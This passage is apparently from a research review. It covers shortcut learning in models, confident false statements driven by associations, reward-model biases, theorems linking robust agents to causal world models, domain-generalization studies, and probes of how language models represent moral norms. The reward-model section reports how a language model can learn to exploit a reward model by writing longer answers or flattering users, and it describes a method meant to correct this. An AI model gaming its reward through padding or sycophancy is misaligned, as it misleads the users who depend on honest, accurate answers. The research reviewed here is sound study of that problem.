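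Shaib and colleagues also tested existing models on classifying the sentiment of tweets. They found which instructions worked for each tweet, then replaced words in both the successful and unsuccessful instructions with synonyms. After this rewording, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy was 0.85 with the instructions that had worked and 0.48 with those that had not. GPT-4o's was 0.69 and 0.36, and Llama-4-Maverick's was 0.33 with both.

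These gaps are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers chose the successful patterns because the model had already answered correctly with them, so even a merely inconsistent model would probably do better on those patterns. OLMo-2-7B is the only one of these models known to have been trained on the data, and the study did not include reasoning models.

### Associations that produce confident false statements

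A surname can be good evidence of where someone was born, but it doesn't determine the birthplace. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, used such associations to study false statements that models make confidently. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city. With probability ρ, a person's surname set the associated attribute; otherwise it was random.

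They trained models similar to GPT-2 on descriptions of half of these people and taught the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about strangers. As ρ increased, the models gave that answer less often and also recalled fewer facts about the people they had studied. Increasing the models' size from 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not help.

Methods for detecting false statements also became much less accurate as ρ increased. Many of them rely on signs of uncertainty, but a model that has learned the surname rule may assign high probability to its guess about an unfamiliar person. When ρ is 0.9, a guess from the surname is right at least 90% of the time, so the model has learned a real regularity, but it wrongly presents the guess as a fact about an individual.

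Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model of learning. In part of the data, 99% of labels agree with a simple rule and 1% do not. A learner that generalizes well will approach a confidence of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 there, including on new cases. A learner that only memorized its examples would have low confidence on everything else, which would make it easy to check but useless on new cases.

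To see whether larger models do the same, the researchers asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B factual questions, ten times each. They measured how strongly the things named in the question were associated with those in the model's usual answer by dividing the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both by the number that mention either. When the association was stronger, the models answered more consistently and reported higher confidence. Right answers also tend to have strong associations with their questions, so this pattern alone could be harmless. But for the two smaller models, on which the researchers could run more detection methods, most methods did little better than chance at separating right from wrong answers when the association was strongest.

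In these experiments, increasing model size up to 1 billion parameters did not reduce the problem, and it still occurred in much larger models. The experiments do not show whether it is as common in GPT-5 as in a smaller model trained on the same text.

### Shortcuts in reward models

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, can also teach shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes agents that learn to call a tool when they see a cue associated with it, whether or not the task requires the tool. Shortcuts can also affect the reward itself.

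Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. In the usual method, the predicted probability that people will prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward model's score. If A scores 2 points more than B, this probability is 88%.

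Suppose people prefer accurate and complete answers, which also tend to be longer. A reward model could predict many of their choices by adding a point for every 100 words. Length would then stand in for quality, as grass did for cows in the photographs. A language model trained with this reward model would learn to write longer answers, including ones that are no more accurate or complete, and length would no longer indicate quality. An agreeable tone can become a shortcut in the same way if people tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

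Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences, for cues that a model could use as shortcuts. In mathematics questions, an instructional opening was associated with the preferred answer, and in factual questions, headings were a strong cue. In one category, length and formatting were associated with the rejected answer, so a reward model that always favoured length would do badly there. They did not test a reward model on these cues, so the results show only which shortcuts the data make available.

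Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose a correction called PRISM that handles several shortcuts together. It measures the length and variety of vocabulary of each answer, and uses GPT-4o to rate qualities such as sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement. It then changes the training loss for each pair to

−log σ(r(A) − r(B) − λ₁K) + λ₂R

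where A is the preferred answer and σ is the function in the previous formula. K is close to 1 when the two answers have similar shortcut features and close to 0 when they differ. Subtracting it requires a larger difference in score when length or tone can't explain the preference, which encourages the model to find some other difference. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the scores and each shortcut feature in a batch of answers, so the model pays a penalty if its scores rise or fall with length.

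Ye and colleagues compared PRISM with a standard reward model built on the same language model, Llama-3.1 8B. The standard model's scores correlated strongly with length and less so with tone and sycophancy, while PRISM's correlations with all three were close to zero. Language models trained with PRISM also won more comparisons against GPT-4's answers than models trained with the other reward models, without giving especially long answers.

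The gains in accuracy were smaller. On RewardBench, PRISM chose the better answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for a standard reward model and 87.0% for the best earlier correction. On RM-Bench, which is designed to expose stylistic shortcuts, it scored 71.0%, and the next best model scored 70.1%. On the hardest RM-Bench questions, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, PRISM scored 46.9%, which is below chance, while URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a model of the same size, scored 53.0%.

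A reward model can have almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy and still score the worse of two answers higher when that answer is better presented. PRISM corrects only for the features its designers choose to measure, and that choice can introduce new errors. Their list also includes helpfulness, which a good reward model should reward.

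## When coping with changed conditions requires a causal model

Correcting a reward model for length or flattery protects it only against shortcuts that its designers thought to measure. An agent that made good decisions whatever changed around it could not depend on any shortcut. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Their theorem covers any kind of agent, including a neural network, but the experiments below mostly test image classifiers and programs that predict one column of a table from the others. None of them tests a language model.

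### Recovering a causal model from choices

Richens and Everitt describe an environment as a set of variables connected by causal mechanisms. An agent makes a decision and receives a utility U, a number that measures how good the result is. Its regret is the utility it loses by not following the best possible policy, or rule for making decisions:

regret = E[U | best policy] − E[U | agent's policy]

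where E is the average over everything that might happen. If the best policy would save 90 patients out of 100 and the agent's policy saves 87, its regret is 3 patients.

The theorem concerns regret after local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing its value or adding 2 to it. It also covers mixtures, in which the intervention is chosen at random. If an agent's regret is at most δ after every mixture of such interventions, its decisions are enough to reconstruct a causal model of everything that affects its utility. The model specifies which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities. It is exact when δ is zero, and its worst-case error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

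The proof relies on where the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent has to decide whether to ventilate an overdose patient whom it can't see. Ventilating earns 9 points more than waiting if the patient has stopped breathing, and 1 point less otherwise. An observer who knows these payoffs wants to find p, the probability that activating the patient's opioid receptors stops their breathing.

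The observer announces a lottery. With probability q, someone activates the receptors, and otherwise someone makes sure that the patient is breathing. On average, ventilating then earns this much more than waiting:

q[9p − (1 − p)] − (1 − q) = 10pq − 1

An agent with no regret will start to ventilate when q exceeds 1/(10p). If the observer varies q and sees the agent switch at 0.25, p must be 0.4. The observer then repeats the test with the receptors blocked instead of activated. If the agent now switches at 0.5, p is 0.2, so the receptors must affect breathing. The observer can recover the whole model by starting with the variables that directly affect utility, then working back to their causes, and then to the causes of those causes.

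The observer's estimates are less precise if the agent has some regret. If the agent's choices can score up to 0.2 points below the best possible, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.2 and q = 0.3 in the first test, and the observer's estimate of p could range from 0.33 to 0.5. With the receptors blocked, the estimate would be between 0.17 and 0.25, so the observer would still see the effect. But if blocking the receptors lowered the probability only from 0.4 to 0.35, the two ranges would overlap and the observer could miss the effect. Richens and Everitt accept that the reconstruction can miss weak causal links. They tested it on 1,000 simulated environments with two hidden variables to measure how its errors depend on regret.

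The theorem has several assumptions:

- The agent copes with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place. This makes its task easier, so the theorem also applies to agents that have to work it out for themselves.
- The agent's decision doesn't change the other variables that determine its utility. Labelling a photograph meets this condition, but driving a car doesn't.
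- No single policy is best in every environment.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions. For example, if a variable changes only the spread of the payoffs and not their average, the best decision stays the same and reveals nothing about that variable.
- The observer knows the utility function and which variables exist.

No benchmark comes close to requiring an agent to cope with every intervention. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to reveal a less complete causal model. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To assess these patients well without retraining, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

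An agent that knows the best decision after every intervention already knows a lot about causes, so the theorem may look circular. Richens and Everitt point out that these decisions depend only on how each intervention affects one quantity, the utility, yet one can infer from them how hidden variables affect one another.

A more important limitation is that the theorem establishes what a robust agent must know, but not how the agent organizes that knowledge. When Richens and Everitt say that an agent has "learned" a causal model, they mean that its policy is informationally equivalent to one, so anyone who had the policy could work out the model. A huge table of the best decision for every lottery would qualify, but it would not count as a world model under the definition by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, which depends on what happens inside a network.

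The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent either. It is often impossible to tell from observational records which of two variables causes the other, so no algorithm could guarantee low regret from such records without further assumptions.

### Agents that pursue goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions change their environment. They consider goals made up of steps, such as carrying out a series of repairs in the right order, and call the number of steps the depth, n. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of achieving any goal of depth n or less is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. From such an agent's choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. The error is at most

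√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, this limit is 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if its results on very long goals are close enough to the best possible. Rare events are an exception. With P = 0.01 and 101 steps, the limit is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent's model might omit the event.

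This proof also relies on choices between two options. For instance, an observer could ask a robot to pull a stiff lever 100 times and choose whether to aim for more than k successes or for k or fewer. If each pull works 40% of the time, a capable robot will switch aims when k is about 40.

Richens and colleagues proved that when an agent pursues only immediate results, its choices put no useful limits on each action's chance of success, even if it always picks the action most likely to work at once. An agent that prefers one lever to another could be facing success rates of 90% and 80%, or of 2% and 1%. It might still have a world model, but its behaviour doesn't require one. Tests that check only whether a network's next move is legal have a similar weakness.

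The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and shows that a less general agent is enough. The agent still has to handle long goals, but each goal needs to combine only two different subgoals.

A world model here means knowledge of what actions do, which is more than the knowledge of the current state that researchers usually probe for. But the 2025 theorem assumes that the effects of actions never change, so it covers new goals but not the changed conditions that the 2024 theorem covers, where the goal stays the same. An agent could know exactly what each of its actions does in one hospital without knowing what would happen if the hospital switched to different drugs.

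### When the causal predictor loses

Both theorems concern agents that succeed across a very wide range of situations. With a narrower range, relying only on causes can be a disadvantage. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an example with three variables. To make it concrete, let X₁ be the dose of an opioid, Y how much the patient's breathing slows, and X₂ how far their blood oxygen falls, all measured relative to their averages:

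X₁ := noise with variance s

Y := X₁ + noise with variance s

X₂ := Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y. The dose causes the slow breathing, and the fall in oxygen is an effect of it. Suppose s is 10 during training. The most accurate linear predictor then uses both features:

predicted Y = (1/11)X₁ + (10/11)X₂

The predictor relies mainly on the effect, oxygen, because oxygen is a precise indicator of breathing when s is large. Its mean squared error is (s + 100)/121, compared with s for a predictor that uses only the dose.

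| s | Error using both features | Error using only the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (training) | 0.91 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.10 |

The causal predictor is more accurate only if s falls below 0.83, a twelfth of its value in training. With smaller changes, using only causes makes predictions worse and brings no benefit in return.

The causal predictor is the only linear predictor whose error stays finite however X₁ and X₂ change. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine fixing X₂ at one million, as a broken oxygen sensor might. The error of the predictor that uses both features then rises to about 800 billion, while the causal predictor's error stays at 10.

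Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a training method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), that looks for such predictors without being told which features are causes. It needs data from several environments, such as hospitals with different values of s. Its practical version minimizes

sum over environments of [error + λ × (slope)²]

The slope measures how the error changes when all the predictions are multiplied by a number slightly above 1. If the slope isn't zero in some environment, rescaling the predictions would make them more accurate there, so the predictor isn't equally suited to all environments. The constant λ sets how much a nonzero slope counts against the predictor.

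Suppose the training environments have s = 10 and s = 20. The predictor above has a slope of zero at s = 10, but −1.65 at s = 20, where it should rely on oxygen even more. The causal predictor has a slope of zero in both environments, but its total error is 30, compared with 1.9 for the predictor that uses both features. Its IRM objective is therefore lower only if λ is above about 10. The penalty is also zero for a predictor that always outputs zero, even though that predictor is useless in every environment.

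### Results on real data

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who proposed IRM, tested it and similar methods on image datasets in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared these methods with ordinary training, which pools the data from all environments and minimizes the average error. No method consistently beat well-tuned ordinary training. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) describes similar results on later benchmarks. It also cites a 2024 theoretical result that, under common assumptions, no method can fundamentally improve on ordinary training in the worst case.

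These comparisons test particular algorithms, which might fail to find the causes. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by choosing the causal features themselves. They used 16 tasks with real tabular data, such as predicting diabetes, income, unemployment and deaths in hospital. Each task had several domains, which for diabetes were racial groups.

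The researchers used existing research to classify the features. In the diabetes task, they counted education and past smoking as causal. They labeled obesity "arguably causal", since diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain, and high blood pressure "anti-causal", meaning an effect of diabetes. They then trained about 42,000 models, including boosted decision trees and transformers.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new ones. Models limited to causal features did little more than predict the most common answer in seven tasks. They also lost at least as much accuracy as the all-feature models when moved to a new domain, and significantly more in seven tasks. In all five tasks that included effects of the target, adding those effects to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains.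 On the eight tasks where IRM and four related methods could run, none of them did better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

A misclassified feature could have distorted these results, so Nastl and Hardt also tried adding or removing single features and tested 500 random subsets of features per task. The one notable exception was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. In that task, removing the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding, improved accuracy in new domains, even though that skill is one of the clearest causes in the study.

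Nastl and Hardt don't conclude that the theory is wrong. It guarantees the lowest worst-case error only if the data include all the direct causes of the target and the mechanism that produces the target stays the same. Survey data rarely include every cause, and social mechanisms vary between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California. The changes between domains may also be mild. If two domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best predictor in one is also the best in the other, whether or not its features are causes.

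Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. They found that several features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had some of the least stable relationships with the target, while many of the other features were stable. They attribute this to mislabelled features or unmeasured causes, and object that Nastl and Hardt didn't check whether the features were stable before using them. The objection explains the result, but the result is still relevant because a practitioner who picked causal features from the research literature would have the same problem.

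Machlanski and colleagues also generated artificial data from a causal feature x and a set of non-causal features r:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise

Linear models trained with s = 1 did better with all the features when s stayed at 1, and better with only x when s changed to −1. However, r helps produce y in this formula, so it is hard to call r non-causal. The experiment shows that a feature becomes harmful when its relationship with the target reverses, which can happen to causes as well as effects.

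Even when conditions don't change, the smallest set of features that contains all the information about a target consists, in theory, of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects, so its causes alone are not the ideal set. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, tested this larger set on 3,450 artificial tasks, with the same conditions in training and testing. When they supplied the true set, the typical error fell by 2% to 35%, depending on the type of model. When they had to estimate the set from data, the estimate rarely did better than using every feature. Leaving out a useful feature generally increases error more than including a useless one, so methods that select causes cautiously are also at a disadvantage.

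### Whether the benchmarks test the right changes

In the opioid example, blood oxygen becomes a poor indicator because the variance of Y falls from 20 to 0.2 while the noise in the oxygen reading stays at 1. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) argues that a benchmark can show whether a method has learned the causes only if its misleading correlations reverse or, as here, become weak enough relative to the noise.

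Many benchmarks don't seem to meet this condition. Models that are more accurate in the training conditions are usually also more accurate in the new ones, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". If shortcuts reduced accuracy in the new conditions, some models that used them to do better in training should do worse in the new conditions. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025) concludes that ordinary training performs best on these benchmarks because they lack the harmful changes they are supposed to test.

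The pattern could also mean that such changes are uncommon in practice. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, offer some evidence against this. They searched widely used benchmarks for groups of test examples on which better training accuracy did not bring better results, and found some whose members had something meaningful in common. A search designed to find exceptions will usually find some, so the result shows that averages can hide failures but not how often a user would encounter them. Nastl and Hardt think supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets on which those methods succeed, and suggest a few candidates, including predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital.

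Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that the guarantees for these methods usually assume many varied training environments, while real projects have only a few. With so few, a method can't check whether a feature that has been stable so far will remain stable. It may also discard information about the causes while removing whatever varies. Ensembles, which combine several networks or average their weights, tend to keep this information, and they have beaten ordinary training by a wide margin on the same benchmarks.

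A few labelled examples from the new conditions can help decide which predictor to use. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) proved that, for linear regression, the number of examples needed to choose reliably between candidate predictors grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new conditions. In the opioid example, Δ is 0.73 at s = 0.1 and 0.03 at s = 0.8, so choosing correctly at s = 0.8 takes about 22 times as many examples, but a wrong choice there adds only 0.03 to the error. Causal knowledge is therefore most useful after a large shift, even if it only narrows the choice to a few candidates.

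It is hard to find conditions that are new to models trained on web data. In older tests, researchers trained a classifier on photographs and tested it on sketches or paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, warn that web-scale datasets cover so many styles that they may already include those used in the test. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) notes that large image models do well on such benchmarks without further training. These models may recognize a sketched dog because they have learned what makes something a dog or because they have seen many sketches.

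### Inferring internal organization from success

In the opioid example, the predictor that relies mostly on an effect is more accurate than the causal one whenever s is above 0.83. High accuracy after a modest change is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on causes. Before using such a test, researchers can build a predictor that uses only the suspected shortcut and check that it fails in the new conditions. If that predictor succeeds, the test can't distinguish a network that learned the causes from one that learned the shortcut.

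A network that uses every available feature may still encode which ones are causes. TabPFN is a transformer that its developers trained on millions of artificial tables, and it predicts a column of a new table without further training. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) reports that a decoder could extract information about causal links from TabPFN's activations, most successfully from layers 4 to 6. The extracted information was less accurate when TabPFN had weights that predicted less well, so the decoder's accuracy depended partly on what TabPFN had learned. As with any probe, this doesn't show whether TabPFN uses the information.

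Success after many different interventions is much stronger evidence of a causal model. Suppose a language model correctly predicted what would happen to a codeine patient given naloxone, to a patient whose body couldn't turn codeine into morphine, and to someone caught with codeine after Parliament moved it to Class A. To keep doing so across enough such changes, including some that no text describes, it would need separate information about the opioid receptor, codeine's metabolism and the law.

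Even then, the model might represent codeine as closer to paracetamol than to heroin. It could keep concepts arranged by usage context and work out the effects of an intervention in later layers, or in a written chain of reasoning. Distinguishing these possibilities would require editing the network's internal representations, such as by removing the opioid action from its representation of codeine.

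## How models represent right and wrong

Hitting a classmate and wearing pajamas to school both break school rules. If the school dropped both rules, there would be nothing wrong with wearing pajamas, but hitting would still hurt the classmate. A language model could encode the wrongness of hitting by the harm it does to the victim, or by the rules against it and the disapproving words that appear near it in text. Harm and disapproval usually occur together, so researchers need cases that separate them, as naloxone does for codeine.

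People disagree about what makes an act wrong, so wrongness has no equivalent of the opioid receptor. But an act's effects on people are facts, and researchers can test whether a model's moral judgments depend on them. Most of the experiments below use open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which are much less capable than the strongest current models.

### Moral and conventional wrongs

The psychologist Elliot Turiel began studying this contrast in the 1970s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*. Turiel and collaborators described a transgression to children and asked whether it would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it, or if it happened in another place or at another time. They classified a judgment as moral if the child thought the act would still be wrong, and as conventional if not. By age four, most children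 distinguished acts like hitting and stealing from acts like chewing gum in class. They usually cited the harm done to explain why the first kind was wrong, and things like rules, expectations and punishment to explain the second.

The question about authority describes an intervention, because it changes the rule but not the act. Whether wearing pajamas is wrong depends on the rule, just as whether an act is a felony depends on a legal system. A model would therefore identify the cause correctly if it tied the wrongness of wearing pajamas to the rule, but not if it did the same for hitting.

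Turiel defined moral transgressions as those that involve harm, injustice or the violation of rights. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt objected that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral transgressions. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris goes further and argues from recent psychology that moral judgment may not be a distinctive kind of judgment. If that is right, a model that used the same process to judge cruelty and bad manners would resemble people in this respect.

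### The same attention heads for every norm

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked for that machinery in 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They point out that a prompt like "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" has moral content, calls for a verdict on someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A part of the network that affects the answer could be responding to any of these. The table shows which prompts should engage such a part under each explanation.

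| Prompt | Responds to moral content | Responds to any norm | Responds to "morally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking a crying child is morally… | yes | yes | yes |
| Mocking a crying child is… | yes | yes | no |
| Avoiding the host at a party is morally… | no | yes | yes |
| Avoiding the host at a party is… | no | yes | no |

The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ in one to three word pieces, such as "Comforting a crying child" and "Mocking a crying child". Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and 227 passed. Of these, 80 concerned morality. Another 107 concerned prudence (such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip), etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. The other 40 described good and bad things, such as harvests, rather than anyone's conduct.

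A model's verdict on a phrase was the total probability it gave to 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable", minus the total for 14 disapproving ones. To measure the effect of an attention head, the researchers copied its output from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse one. For example, if copying one head's output raises the verdict on mocking from −0.40 to −0.30, that head's effect is 0.10. If the effects of all the heads add up to 2, its share of the total is 5%.

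Using shares instead of raw effects makes a large difference. In an earlier set of pairs, almost every head had a larger raw effect on the moral pairs than on the controls, so a test of raw effects would have labelled 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B as moral.

In each model, the researchers took the ten heads that stood out most on the earlier moral pairs and tested them on the new ones. With "morally" in the prompt, these heads accounted for 1.00 times as large a share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The heads therefore behave as if they respond to any norm.

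The models also depend on these heads. When the prompt included "morally", replacing the heads' output with its average typically reduced the preference for the better phrase by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on the other norms. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments, removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

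The heads also respond when no norm is involved. In 58 further pairs, something good or bad happened to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle, and nobody was to blame. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about norms. Their share was about a fifth lower on pairs about things rather than people, but still well above that of random heads.

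The heads' share was also about the same for aesthetic norms, such as trimming rather than hacking the hedges of a historic mansion. Breaking these norms hurts nobody, so the result fits a general sense of good and bad better than a harm-based account, which would predict that the heads track how well people fare. Liga and colleagues can't say exactly what the heads compute, and a shared step could still receive different information about each kind of norm.

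The result applies mainly to verdicts that a model expresses in evaluative words. When the models had to choose between the two phrases as option A and option B, removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only about half of the models. The instruction-tuned models also completed plain text, so the experiments did not test how they answer in a conversation.

### Telling the norms apart

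The models represent which kind of norm applies. Liga and colleagues gave them five worked examples and asked them to complete phrases ending in "is a matter of". In 81% to 92% of cases, the models gave the highest probability to the standard the annotators had chosen, compared with 20% for guessing.

To test whether this information affects the verdict, the researchers took the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters and estimated the direction in each model's activations that leads it towards words such as "morality". Removing that direction, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, weakened the verdict on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. Verdicts on other pairs changed less or not at all. These figures may understate how much the models rely on this information, because the researchers changed only one direction at one layer and other layers may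 hold copies.

Results for features were quite different. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. Most of the features that Liga and colleagues had identified as separating moral prompts from neutral ones were responding to the word "morally". When a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally", their activity was 70% to 99% of its level on moral phrases. When a moral phrase lacked the word, their activity fell to between 1% and 33% of that level. These features also captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so the models may encode moral content that the features miss.

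The experiment that comes closest to isolating harm used 23 sets of "twins", phrases that describe the same risk to different people. For example, one phrase describes driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and its twin describes driving off without fastening your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the twin that endangered someone else 90% of the time. The models also gave that twin harsher verdicts in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and milder verdicts in none.

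These models treat the paired seatbelt cases differently, so they respond to who bears the harm and not only to the unfastened seatbelt. They might do so because they represent the consequences, or because phrases like "your child's" are more common in text about duties to others.

### Moral verdicts that affect grammar and prices

If models use one system for all evaluation, their judgments of different kinds of good might interfere with one another. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested this in *Value Entanglement* with descriptions of 17 acts, from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling counterfeit cancer medication. They wrote four versions of each description with different numbers of grammatical errors, and asked people and models to rate the grammar.

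People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but Qwen2.5 7B's ratings had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" at −3.77, although the sentence is grammatical. Larger open models also showed this effect, with correlations of 0.39 in Qwen2.5 72B and 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B, but the closed models did not.

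The morality of a scene did affect how some closed models rated the economic value of an object in it. Each scene included an added object, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. The objects' real prices were unrelated to the morality of the act, but the models' economic ratings correlated with their moral ratings, at 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Some of this may come from models rating the whole scene instead of the object.

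To test whether moral value caused the errors, Cho and colleagues reversed the activations of open models along a moral direction. The models' ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. Removing the direction had not produced reliable effects, so the evidence comes from a fairly strong intervention.

A shared system would produce this kind of interference. But if the models used a single scale of good and bad, bad grammar should also lower their moral ratings, and the moral ratings of Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B hardly depended on grammar. The models seem to have partly separate evaluations, with the moral one strong enough to affect the others.

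### Questions about rules and questions about consequences

Moral philosophers distinguish judging an act by whether it follows a rule from judging it by its results. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B represent this difference. Some questions asked whether an act was acceptable given a social rule, and others whether it was acceptable given its effects on the people involved. The right answer was "acceptable" for half the questions in each group.

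Linear probes found two separate directions. In all three models, position along the "style" direction had a correlation of at least 0.87 with whether the question mentioned a rule or consequences, and almost none with the right answer. Position along the other direction correlated strongly with the right answer and hardly at all with whether the question mentioned a rule or consequences. So the models don't represent rules and strictness as the same thing.

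Adding the style direction to Qwen's activations shifted its answers more than twice as much as adding random directions of the same size. However, it made "acceptable" more likely for every combination of question and right answer, which looks more like leniency than a change in reasoning. Shi disputes this interpretation using ten scenarios in which the rule and the consequences point to different answers. Steering raised accuracy on the rule questions from four out of ten to seven, and left accuracy on the consequence questions at eight. But a general push towards "acceptable" could have produced the same result if the three answers that changed were the closest to changing.

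The more serious problem is that vocabulary alone could explain the style probe's accuracy. The probe classified every benchmark question correctly, but so did a classifier that only counted words. On 32 questions that Shi wrote with new phrasings, the probe got 19 right, while a hand-made list of keywords got 24. Random guessing would get 19 or more right about one time in five.

These results support only the conclusion that models respond differently to two ways of asking a moral question. They don't show that models use two kinds of moral reasoning. On neutral prompts, position along the style direction was unrelated to whether the model reasoned from rules or from consequences. Removing the two directions also had almost no selective effect, so the models don't need them to reach a verdict. Shi accepts most of these limits and describes the result as sensitivity to style.

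### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory offers a finer division of people's moral concerns into basic kinds: usually care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added in some versions. It predicts that care and fairness, which protect individuals, form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold communities together, form another.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, tested 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on 1,325 short scenarios, most of which GPT-5 mini wrote and people then checked. For each moral foundation, they calculated the direction from the average activations for breaches of social norms to the average for that foundation's scenarios. They then checked whether this direction separated Reddit posts that people labelled with the foundation from non-moral posts.

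The separation appeared for all five foundations in all seven models that had received no further training after pretraining. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure aligned with human judgments can emerge from text alone. But the separation was weak. The median model's AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, where 0.5 is chance. These scores are somewhat too high because they come from the layer where each foundation separated best.

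Adding a moral foundation's direction to a model's activations raised the model's agreement with that foundation's items on a moral questionnaire in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. A direction for the vocabulary of loyalty would probably also raise agreement with the loyalty items, since those items use that vocabulary.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for the predicted grouping in three OLMo models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, using 40 pairs of moral and neutral sentences for each of six moral foundations. The probe directions for the foundations were distinct but overlapped, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The shared part may be moral, but it could also be emotional charge, which Reblitz-Richardson did not rule out.

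The foundations showed no sign of forming the two predicted groups. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth at any layer among the ten possible ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three. With only ten possible splits, the predicted one would rank first by chance one time in ten, so the test could not have produced a statistically significant result.

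Yu and colleagues did not find the predicted grouping either, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. In 12 of their 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, and in most of them sanctity was far from everything else. Reblitz-Richardson instead found that care and sanctity usually grouped together. The studies used different models and comparisons, so it is hard to know whether either arrangement would appear again. Yu and colleagues also cite research showing that the predicted grouping varies between cultures, so a model without it may still resemble people.

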